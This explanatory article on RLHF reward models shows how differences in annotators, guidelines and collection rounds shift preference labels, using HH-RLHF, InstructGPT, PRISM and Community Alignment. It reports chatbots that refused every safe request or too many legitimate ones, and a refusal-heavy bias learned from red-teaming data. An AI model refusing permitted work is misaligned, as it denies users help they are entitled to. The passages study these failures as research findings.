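# Reward model failures caused by changes in who collected the preference data and how

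## How preference data is made and what can change between sources

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number estimating how much people would like the answer. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Next, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

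The same two answers can receive a different preference label if the annotators, their instructions or the labelling interface changes. A reward model trained on one group's choices can therefore misjudge answers by another group's standard, even when both groups labelled carefully.

### Collecting a preference pair

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, describes the usual routine for collecting preference data. Annotators wrote a prompt, received answers from two variants of the model, and chose one according to Meta's criteria. They marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The prompt, the two answers and the label make one preference pair. Meta gathered more than a million of these pairs, in weekly batches.

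Other projects ask annotators for preferences in different ways. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Developers usually reduce the ratings from either scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Many developers buy their labels from a vendor that recruits and manages the annotators. The buyer and vendor agree on instructions, often a long document full of corner cases, and the vendor delivers labels weekly. A typical contract lasts perhaps six weeks. The early weeks are for calibration, and Lambert, in *Preference Data*, expects buyers to throw out a larger share of those batches. The kind of labels a buyer receives may therefore change even within a single contract.

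From here on, a *source* is one combination of annotators, vendor, guidelines, interface and collection round. *Provenance* is the record of which source each preference pair came from.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that item A beats item B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

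P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 3 means little by itself.

To obtain r, developers usually add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number. They then train the network to minimise −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. This penalty is near zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen one's. In the standard set-up, the network receives only a prompt and an answer, so the same function r is used for all annotators. Anything else that affected the label, such as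 who gave it, under which guidelines, or at what hour of a shift, is *hidden context*.

Researchers usually test a reward model by its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing would score 50% on average. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch, and its helpfulness reward model reached 63.2% on the helpfulness pairs. Accuracy was 80.7% on pairs where annotators had called the chosen answer significantly better, and 54.7% on pairs where they had called it negligibly better or were unsure.

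These numbers look low partly because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every pair were equally uncertain, that rate would mean that a person picks the option they usually prefer 80% of the time, so a reward model could agree with their labels at most 80% of the time.

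Accuracy also depends on how the test labels were produced. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each pair. Training on one randomly chosen label per pair raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% when the test used one annotator's label per pair. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%. Those pairs are probably easier to judge as well as more reliably labeled, so the two tests do not measure the same thing.

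The simplest way to use the scores is to generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Meta also fine-tuned its model on such answers, a method called rejection sampling, and later added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the score as its reward.

Preference labels may come from people with little connection to the model that learns from them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, ran RLHF against an off-the-shelf reward model and collected no new labels. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained a *judge*, a language model that compares answers in words, on a blend of a commissioned dataset, votes from the public comparison site LMArena and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) again relied mainly on RLHF to train the model that teaches chat behaviour, using data that included newly collected preferences.

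### Three distributions and what moves them

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three distributions:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two answers | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, two answers).

To make preference data, someone supplies a prompt, one or more language models usually produce the answers, and someone, usually a person, labels them. Separating the prompts, answers and labels matters because two datasets can differ in any one of these while looking alike in the others.

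Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how the way candidate answers are generated affects what preference data can capture. Both gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations that touch on their values. PRISM sampled answers from 21 language models with high randomness, whereas Community Alignment prompted a single model for four answers expressing diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that the answers in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. Those in Community Alignment differ in content, such as whether they mention the environment. Annotators cannot express a preference on a question if both answers in every pair take the same position on it.

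The table gives the factors that each kind of change can move. "Prompt" includes the earlier turns of a conversation.

| What changes | Prompts | Answers, given the prompt | Labels, given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator pool | Yes, if annotators write them | No | Yes |
| Vendor | Yes, through the people it recruits | Not by itself | Yes |
| Guidelines | Yes, if they say what to ask | Yes, if annotators rewrite answers | Yes |
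| Interface | Yes, for example live chat or stored conversations | Yes, if it draws on different models | Yes |
| Collection round | Yes | Yes, when newer models write them | Yes, with new recruits or revised rules |

Identical preference labels can come from different processes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue, demographics and interface design among the things that make human judgments vary. Fatigue can slightly change how the same person judges responses over the course of a day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit for such shifts within one rater, though it presents them as a possibility to investigate.

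A vendor's effect on the data is hard to separate from the effect of the people it recruits. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from Nvidia, used annotators from two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, so a single dataset can have more than one source. *Llama 2* reports that model performance differed markedly between data from different vendors and platforms, but those data were answers that annotators wrote themselves, not preference labels, so this is only indirect evidence here.

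Guidelines can change both the prompts annotators write and how they judge the replies, as Meta's safety guidelines did by directing annotators to focus on adversarial prompts. Quality control changes only the labels. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Nvidia used about 1,000 annotators, up from 200 for the dataset's predecessor, and clarified the guidelines with the vendor during collection. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and kept only the three ratings that agreed most out of up to five. Removing dissenting ratings was bound to raise agreement, and agreement did rise. Some of the lost dissent was surely error, but some may have been a minority's real opinion.

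Several things can change at once in a new collection round. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model whose training data ended with a batch from September 2024. On stored conversations, its accuracy was 72.5% on that batch and between 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three, although the team had kept its guidelines nearly constant. On conversations where annotators chatted live with the chat model, accuracy was 60.8% on the September batch and close to chance on the later ones. User traffic and the chat model had also changed between batches, so the drop cannot be attributed to the annotators.

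Comparisons between published datasets have the same problem. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models across several datasets that differed in prompt length, answer length and labeling method, with human gradings in one and GPT-4's evaluations in another. It concluded that these differences do not identify any one factor as the cause of the lost accuracy. Isolating the effect of the labels requires an *overlap set*, in which two or more sources independently label identical prompts and answer pairs.

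### Provenance shift and policy shift

*Provenance shift* is a difference in source between the data a reward model was trained on and the data or people it is meant for. In text classification the term has a narrower meaning, which Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) define in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* as a change between training and use in how often each label occurs within each source. In one of their examples, a hospital contributes clinical notes that its staff picked out because they were likely to mention drug abuse. A classifier learns to recognise that hospital's notes from incidental features and to expect drug abuse in them. When the hospital switches to sending ordinary notes, the classifier predicts drug abuse too often. The broader definition suits preference data because two sources can give opposite labels to the same text, whereas whether a note mentions drug abuse does not depend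 on who reads it.

A different problem arises from the training of the language model itself. As reinforcement learning proceeds, the model (the *policy*, in the jargon) writes answers that look less and less like those in the preference data, and the reward model has to score texts of a kind it never saw. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this as a shift in the answers alone. They show that unlimited data from the old policy does not cure it, because the scoring function that fits the old answers best is generally not the one that fits the new answers best. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the new policy would be likely to produce. The weight is a ratio:

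[Pr(answers under new policy) × Pr(label | answers)] / [Pr(answers under old policy) × Pr(label | answers)].

People's judgment of a given pair is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels and the method needs no new labels. In a summarisation experiment with a small language model, where a larger reward model stood in for human raters, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

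Under provenance shift the label term no longer cancels, because the labels themselves differ between groups. Calculating the right weights would require knowing how the target group labels, which means collecting labels from them. The two shifts can also occur together in practice. Meta gathered fresh comparisons on its latest model before each new round of tuning, because reward model accuracy falls quickly as the answers change. This is a sensible remedy for policy shift, but each fresh batch is also a new collection round, which may bring changes in staff or guidelines.

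### Two pools in one dataset

An invented example shows how a mixture of sources produces failure without any bad labels. Take a kind of request that always gets the same two answers, answer 1 short and direct, answer 2 longer and more cautious. Annotator pool A supplies 80% of the labels and prefers answer 1 in 70% of cases. Pool B supplies the other 20% and prefers answer 1 in only 30%. Nobody records which pool a label came from. The share of all labels that favour answer 1 is

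0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

The Bradley-Terry model reproduces a 62% preference with a score gap of about 0.49. Any gap above zero ranks answer 1 first every time, so the reward model agrees with pool A's labels 70% of the time and with pool B's 30% of the time. A model trained only on B's labels would rank answer 2 first and agree with B's labels 70% of the time. The *transfer gap* is how much less often a reward model agrees with the target pool's labels than a model trained on those labels does. For pool B, it is 40 percentage points.

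Ordinary testing would not reveal this. The model scores 62% on held-out pairs from the same mixture, close to the 63.2% that Meta reported for real data, and a developer could easily take the 38% it gets wrong for noise. *PAFO* (2026), which presents a method for personalised reward models, describes it as normal for a model trained on everyone's data to learn the preferences of the majority group.

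Collecting more of the same data does not help B. With only ten labels there is about a 13% chance that most of them happen to favour answer 2, which would suit B. With 100 labels the chance is below 1%, and with 10,000 it is negligible. The estimate settles ever more firmly on 62%, which is the correct rate for the mixture and the wrong one for both pools. (A theorem on how reward models aggregate mixed labels extends the analysis beyond two answers.)

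In practice, a small score gap is a poor warning of disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models give gaps on contested pairs much like those on pairs where annotators agree, even after training on every annotator's label. Even a perfectly calibrated gap would not show whether annotators disagree with each other, since 62% could equally describe a single pool of annotators who each waver between the two responses.

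If the two pools wrote noticeably different prompts, the model could identify the pool from the wording and rank the answers differently for each. That would help most people in B, but not those who write like A.

Changing the mix of annotators can change the ranking. Suppose pool B's share of the labels rises to 60% under the next contract. The pooled rate becomes 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46, and a reward model trained on the new batch ranks answer 2 first, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

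## One dataset labelled under two sets of instructions

Unlike the two pools in the invented example, people who want the same thing can still disagree if they are given different instructions. HH-RLHF (the HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), a dataset of preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic, is a much-studied case. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built it from two separate tasks.

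In both tasks a crowdworker chatted with a language model, saw two answers at each turn and picked one. For the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness task, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* answer. Developers flip the red-teaming choices before training, so the less harmful answer counts as preferred. Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The base dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones, and the later rounds dealt almost entirely with helpfulness.

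Flipping a choice gives the right label for a single pair, but the instruction also shaped the rest of the conversation. Whichever answer a worker picked became part of the chat, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve from turn to turn while red-teaming conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues later considered this a mistake for training. Beyond the first turn, their training data had no examples of sophisticated answers to dangerous requests, and a bare refusal was enough to earn a high score. Some of their early chatbots recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Asking workers for the less harmful answer instead also led to errors, because some workers found it confusing to choose against the harm they had just tried to provoke.

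People who reuse the data can easily overlook that it came from two tasks. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, states that the company collected the two kinds of comparison separately. But *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the chosen answer in each HH-RLHF pair as "more helpful and less harmful", a combined judgement that Anthropic never asked its workers to make.

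### Training on one half and testing on the other

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all red-teaming data, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. Models trained on only one kind scored far below 50% on the other, so they must have learned preferences that usually picked the wrong response there. For example, a model that favours refusals would score well on red-teaming pairs and badly on ordinary requests.

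Mixing the two kinds of data largely fixed this. Reward models trained on both did well on both, and uneven mixtures affected larger models less. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness pairs from one to ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a model trained on both may in effect first identify the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard. This works only if the labelling instructions can be inferred from the prompt.

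### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses mathematically what happens when the prompt does not reveal which set of instructions the labeller followed. The term *hidden context* comes from this paper, which uses it to cover even momentary lapses of judgement.

In this set-up, the value of an answer depends on both the answer and the hidden context. The probability that answer a beats answer b is the share of contexts in which a is worth more than b, with ties counting as half. The *Borda count* of an answer, named after an old voting rule, is its average probability of beating the alternatives. By the theorem, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts.

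The proof starts from the point at which training can no longer reduce its loss. There, leaving aside a small correction that keeps the scores finite, every answer a satisfies

Σ sigmoid(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a beats c),

where both sums run over all the other answers c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually gets. Predicted wins go up with the score, so an answer with more wins overall needs a higher score.

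With only two answers, this means the majority wins, as in the example of the two pools. A third answer makes the outcome less obvious. In an example from the paper, restated here in terms of people, 60% of annotators value answer A at 10 points and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is worth 3 points to 90% of annotators, including everyone who likes A, and 1 point to the others. Everyone values answer C at 2 points.

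| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average share of wins | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 6 |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 65% | 2.8 |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 25% | 2 |

A has the highest average value and beats each rival with a majority, but the reward model ranks B first because B wins so often against C. Without C in the data, A would come first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included. Annotators could also exploit this. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 35% and A would win.

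A simpler problem is that a majority can outvote a minority that has more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most of them come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to the other 80%, who find it annoying. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so mentioning it does more good than harm, but it loses four comparisons out of five.

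No algorithm can fix this using comparisons alone. The paper proves this with two hypothetical populations. In the first, half the people think answer b is 3 points better than answer a, and half think it is 1 point worse. In the second, half think b is 1 point better, and half think it is 3 points worse. On average, b is better in the first population and worse in the second, but both populations produce evenly split labels.

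If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of answers, and a model free to give each answer any score. Real datasets usually compare two answers to the same prompt once, and a neural network has to generalise from one prompt to the next. The theorem therefore suggests what can go wrong with HH-RLHF, but an experiment is needed to measure how much does.

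### The experiment with mixed instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on HH-RLHF with its original labels. As Bai and colleagues had suspected, the models scored responses by harmfulness if the request was harmful and by helpfulness otherwise. They could do this because the labelling instruction, though missing from the input, was easy to infer from the prompt.

To keep the type of request from revealing which instruction its label followed, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite instruction. Some ordinary requests now had harmlessness labels, and some red-teaming requests had helpfulness labels. The researchers then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 into three reward models, one for each instruction and one for the combined data.

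The researchers then tested the reward models in two ways. The first test used 187 prompts written to trick chatbots into answering requests they should refuse. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful answer, and the researchers counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. The second test measured pairwise accuracy on HH-RLHF's held-out helpfulness pairs, using the original workers' labels.

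| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher about half the time, which makes sense because an answer that does what the user asked is usually more helpful than a refusal. The harmlessness model almost never did, but it was useless for judging helpfulness, with a transfer gap of 72.6 − 49.5 = 23.1 percentage points on the helpfulness pairs.

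The combined model lost 4.4 points of accuracy on helpfulness and still got a quarter of the adversarial pairs wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that mixing two competing objectives in one reward model is one reason chatbots are vulnerable to adversarial prompts. But adding the harmlessness labels halved the error rate compared with helpfulness labels alone, so the mixture is harmful only in comparison with a model that applies the right standard to each prompt. The test measured only scores, and nobody trained a chatbot on these reward models to see whether it would give the harmful answers.

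### A score with a spread

The same paper proposes a way to notice hidden context without having recorded it. *Distributional preference learning* replaces the single score with a range of possible scores. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs an average μ and a spread σ for each answer, and predicts

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. A large spread pulls the prediction towards 50%. During training, an answer that wins and loses in ways its average can't explain ends up with a large spread, and more data will not shrink it if the labels really do conflict. A second, *categorical* version drops the bell curve and assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

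The spreads give a diagnostic for the whole dataset, called r-squared:

r² = variance of the averages / (variance of the averages + average of the squared spreads).

An r-squared near 1 means that the text of the answers explains nearly all the variation in their scores. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but 0.53 was the value for the combined labels in the first and for the harmlessness labels alone in the second. A developer therefore needs a baseline from data with a known source to interpret a low r-squared. Even then, careless labelling would lower r-squared as conflicting instructions do, because the method treats both as hidden context.

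Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. Their risk-averse score is the 1st percentile of an answer's range, which for a normal distribution lies 2.33 spreads below the average. Suppose a refusal has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.3, while a harmful answer has an average of 1.5 and a spread of 0.8. Ranking by average would put the harmful answer first. The 1st percentile is about 0.3 for the refusal and −0.4 for the harmful answer, so the risk-averse score puts the refusal first.

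With this cautious score, the categorical model preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of the adversarial pairs (25 pairs), against 25.1% (47 pairs) for the standard reward model. The two models differ in type as well as in score, but the improvement came entirely from the cautious score. When the categorical model used its average score, it did worse than the standard model, at 32.1%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either score, two points below the standard model's. Switching to the cautious score helped the mean-and-variance model less, lowering its rate from 30.5% to 20.3%, and reduced its accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

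These 2023 results come from a small model and 187 test pairs, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current reward models. The method's advantage is that it works without a record of which instruction produced which label. Where such a record exists, a developer can instead train separate scores for each source.

### Separating the instructions from the prompts

The two halves of the original HH-RLHF dataset differ in their instructions, their prompts and the direction in which the conversations drift. All three differences affect the far-below-chance results of Bai and colleagues, so we can't use those results to isolate the effect of the instructions.

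Relabelling largely removes the difference in prompts, and the results suggest that the prompts mattered. A model trained only on harmlessness labels now scored 49.5% on helpfulness, about the same as guessing and not far below it. One plausible reason is that its training data now included ordinary requests, where the harmless answer need not be a refusal. The two projects also used different language models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

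However, relabelling also changed who did the labelling. On ordinary requests, people gave all the helpfulness labels and GPT-3.5 gave all the harmlessness labels, and on red-teaming requests this was reversed. For either kind of prompt, a difference between the helpfulness and harmlessness labels could therefore come from the instructions or the labeller. Even when both followed the same instruction, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human label only 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about the same agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. To isolate the effect of the instructions, the same labellers would need to judge the same examples under both sets.

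Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) reused the relabelled data in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, varying how closely the instruction followed the type of prompt. At one extreme, as in the original dataset, every ordinary request had a helpfulness label and every red-teaming request had a harmlessness label. At the other, the instruction did not depend on the type of prompt. Their models received the instruction as an input, whereas it was hidden from the 2023 models.

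They tested the models on mismatched examples, such as a red-teaming request judged for helpfulness. Reward models trained on the original pairing scored just below 55% on these, although they did well on examples that matched their training. Accuracy on the mismatched examples rose as the training data included more of them. A model trained only on helpfulness labels for ordinary requests has little basis for predicting how a helpfulness annotator would judge a dangerous one, even when the instruction is specified.

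The labeller complicates this result too. With the original pairing, people produced all the training labels, while GPT-3.5 produced all the labels on mismatched test examples. Some of the lost accuracy could reflect the change of labeller, and some of the recovery could come from learning how GPT-3.5 labels. The study builds on the 2023 data but does not repeat the 2023 experiment, so it does not independently check the 25.1% or the 13.4%.

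### Guidelines that change over time

HH-RLHF used its two sets of instructions side by side. A developer can also change the instructions partway through a project, and then the old and new labels follow different rules even if the same people do the labelling.

OpenAI changed its labelling priorities between training and evaluating InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a team of about 40 contractors produced the training comparisons and carried out the main evaluations. When criteria clashed, for instance because a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI put helpfulness first during training. For the final evaluations, it asked the labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the paper describes as "what we really care about". The reward model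 therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one used to judge the finished chatbot.

The labellers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, but this is only weak evidence that changing the instructions was harmless. Sexual or violent content, harmful advice and similar problems appeared too rarely in the customers' prompts for the researchers to find significant differences between models. A failure that occurred only on requests where the two sets of priorities conflict would barely change the overall win rate.

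One of the questions also changed. Earlier in the project, labellers marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much guesswork about how someone would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Pooling the early and late labels as "harm" would mix two definitions.

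In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) write that safety labels can become outdated as guidelines change in response to more capable models or new user behaviour. Fixing this often means relabelling or collecting new data, which is slow and expensive. Their method keeps the detailed policy out of the preference labels. A language model estimates the probability that each of a set of simple statements is true of an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. The method then adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the reward model's score. When the policy changes, developers can edit the statements and refit the weights in minutes on a laptop.

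The paper includes one test with labels that really were out of date. A chatbot trained against a reward model built on old safety data refused too many legitimate requests. Adding the rules made it safer and reduced these refusals by 10%. This shows that the rules can compensate for a poor reward model, but it doesn't measure the effect of the outdated guidelines, which would also require an overlap set.

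Vague instructions can be as harmful as outdated ones. In one of OpenAI's experiments, the instructions left room for annotators' own assumptions. Some annotators judging answers to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is of no use to people in other countries.

Mu and colleagues also asked annotators to collect four varied answers to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7, but did not say how often the set for a safe request should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal marked as bad, and the data as a whole contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The first chatbot trained on this data refused every safe request in the evaluation set, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The annotators may have rated every answer correctly. The researchers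 repaired the data without re-rating any answers, by replacing one of the weaker answers to every safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

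## A second wave of recruits and other changes between collection rounds

A developer can keep the same guidelines and still get a different kind of data in the next collection round, because new people label the answers or a newer model writes them. PRISM and Community Alignment, the two public datasets of conversations about people's values, can be used to study both changes.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in a single round. They recruited 1,500 English speakers in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They matched their British and American samples to census data, and ran 33 separate studies in other countries so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate the rest of the sample. Participants opened a conversation, received answers from up to four of 21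 language models, and rated each answer on a slider. The model with the highest rating then wrote two answers at every later turn.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected the Community Alignment dataset in two waves for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked a vendor to recruit people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The first wave, in April and May 2025, missed these targets. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the labelling software. Education was the hardest to balance, partly because crowdworkers tend to be well educated and partly because everyone had to know some English to follow the instructions. The second wave, in September and October 2025, therefore targeted the groups that the first had missed. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct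 wrote all the answers in both waves, so differences between them can't come from a change of model.

### Measuring what a reward model memorises

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used both datasets to find out which preference pairs a reward model gets right only after seeing them in training. Their measure, *counterfactual memorization*, is

average P(correct), pair in the training data − average P(correct), pair held out,

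where P(correct) is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's actual choice. Suppose models that trained on a pair give the preferred answer a probability of 90% on average, and models that never saw the pair give it 55%. The pair's memorization score is then 0.35. A score near zero can mean that a pair is easy (95% and 94%) or that the models never learn it (52% and 51%), so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

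These averages require many reward models, so the researchers drew 25 subsets of each dataset and trained one model on each. Every pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. The researchers included or left out all of a person's pairs together, because a model could otherwise learn someone's tastes from their other choices. Each reward model started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters.

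PRISM supplied 57,900 pairs, and Community Alignment supplied 137,000 from about 770 people in India and the United States who had chatted in English. The Community Alignment figure is higher than the number of decisions people made, because a person who picks one answer out of four produces three pairs.

After three passes through the data, the models reached 63% accuracy on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. One pass would have given 65% and 72%, but the researchers used three to study memorization. Developers who stop earlier should see less memorization.

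To explain the memorization scores, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict them from features of each pair, such as the difference in length between the answers, the annotator's background and, in PRISM, the models that wrote the answers. They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors, to assign each feature a share of each prediction.

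### The second wave in Community Alignment

In Community Alignment, the strongest influence on memorization was how clearly people favoured one answer over the others. The second strongest was who the annotator was, mostly because of people with no education beyond secondary school. The reward models did worse on this group's pairs than on other annotators' pairs, even among pairs the models had trained on, and the gap was larger on pairs they had not seen.

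Education level was not an input to the reward models, so it could affect them only through the group's prompts and choices. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics discussed. The clearest difference was in recruitment. The second wave included no graduates, and its recruits with at most a secondary education made up about 13% of the users in the analysis, compared with about 2% for first-wave recruits with the same education.

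Verhoeven and colleagues therefore treat the recruitment wave as an artefact of the dataset that the reward models memorised. They may be right, but education and wave overlap too much to separate their effects in this data. Comparing people with the same education across waves would rely on about 15 people from the first wave. Pay is a further complication, because the vendor set hourly rates by education level and country.

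The group's labels might also be noisier. A reward model can memorize random labels but can't use them to predict new ones, so random labels produce high memorization scores too. Zhang and colleagues guarded against careless work by giving annotators ten training tasks, slipping in tests where only one answer was relevant to the prompt, auditing written explanations, and removing more than 350 people. These checks make carelessness less likely, but someone can pass them all and still choose inconsistently between two reasonable answers.

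The public data would allow a more direct test. The less-educated group supplied about 30,000 pairs (22% of the total), which should be enough to train a small reward model on that group alone. If this model predicted the choices of group members left out of training better than a model trained on an equal amount of other people's data, the group would have preferences of its own that the other data doesn't capture. If neither model predicted them well, noise would be the more likely explanation.

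### Which model wrote the answer

In PRISM, the annotator's background mattered much less. The strongest influence on memorization was which of the 21 language models had written the two answers. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, but they could distinguish their styles.

Recognising a language model's style is a fairly good way to predict people's choices in this dataset. The reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the participants' ranking, with about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. The shortcut fails when someone prefers an answer from a model that is usually less popular. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs of this kind, but only moderately worse on those in their training data, because they had memorised many of the exceptions. When the same language model had written both answers, its style could not help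 predict which was better, and performance fell substantially even on the training pairs.

Some of this is legitimate learning, since the popular models probably wrote better answers. However, reinforcement learning usually uses a reward model to compare several answers from the single chat model being trained, so learning which company's chatbot people prefer doesn't help.

The PRISM and Community Alignment results are all associations. The researchers did not remove a feature from the data and retrain, so they cannot show that the recruitment wave or the writing model caused the errors. The memorization scores are also noisy because each pair has only five held-out results, and the features explained 39% of the variation in these scores in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. A smaller repeat on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, but developers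 often use much larger reward models.

### Inflated test scores

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs drawn at random from the same dataset as its training data. Any shortcut that works in the training data then works in the test as well. To take invented numbers, suppose that different models wrote the two answers in 60% of the test pairs, and that favouring the more popular model is enough to get 75% of these right. On the other 40%, where one model wrote both answers, accuracy is 55%. The test result is

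0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 55% = 67%.

A developer would report 67%, but the 55% is the better guide to how the reward model will perform when it compares answers from a single new chat model.

A reward model's test score can be inflated when the same annotators appear in both the training and test data. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. If a developer randomly sets aside a fifth of all comparisons for testing, about 54 of that person's choices end up in the training data and 13 in the test data. A reward model that can identify the person from their prompts can use what it learned from the 54 choices to predict the other 13. It could not do this for an annotator who was absent from the training data.

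Keeping each person's data together, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, prevents this. But their held-out users still came from the same recruitment waves as the training users and rated answers by the same models, so even their accuracies of 63% and 69% may be too optimistic for a new collection round. They recommend tests that leave out whole groups of users or whole answering models, but they did not run one, so their study does not measure any inflation in the scores.

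As with the two pools in the invented example, the overall score can hide low accuracy on one group. Accuracy of 58% on the less-educated annotators' pairs and 72% on the rest would still average 69%.

### Rounds with better answers

In an RLHF project, the chat model usually improves between collection rounds, so annotators compare better and better answers. Bai and colleagues collected HH-RLHF this way, in three tranches.

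| Tranche | What wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early chat model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
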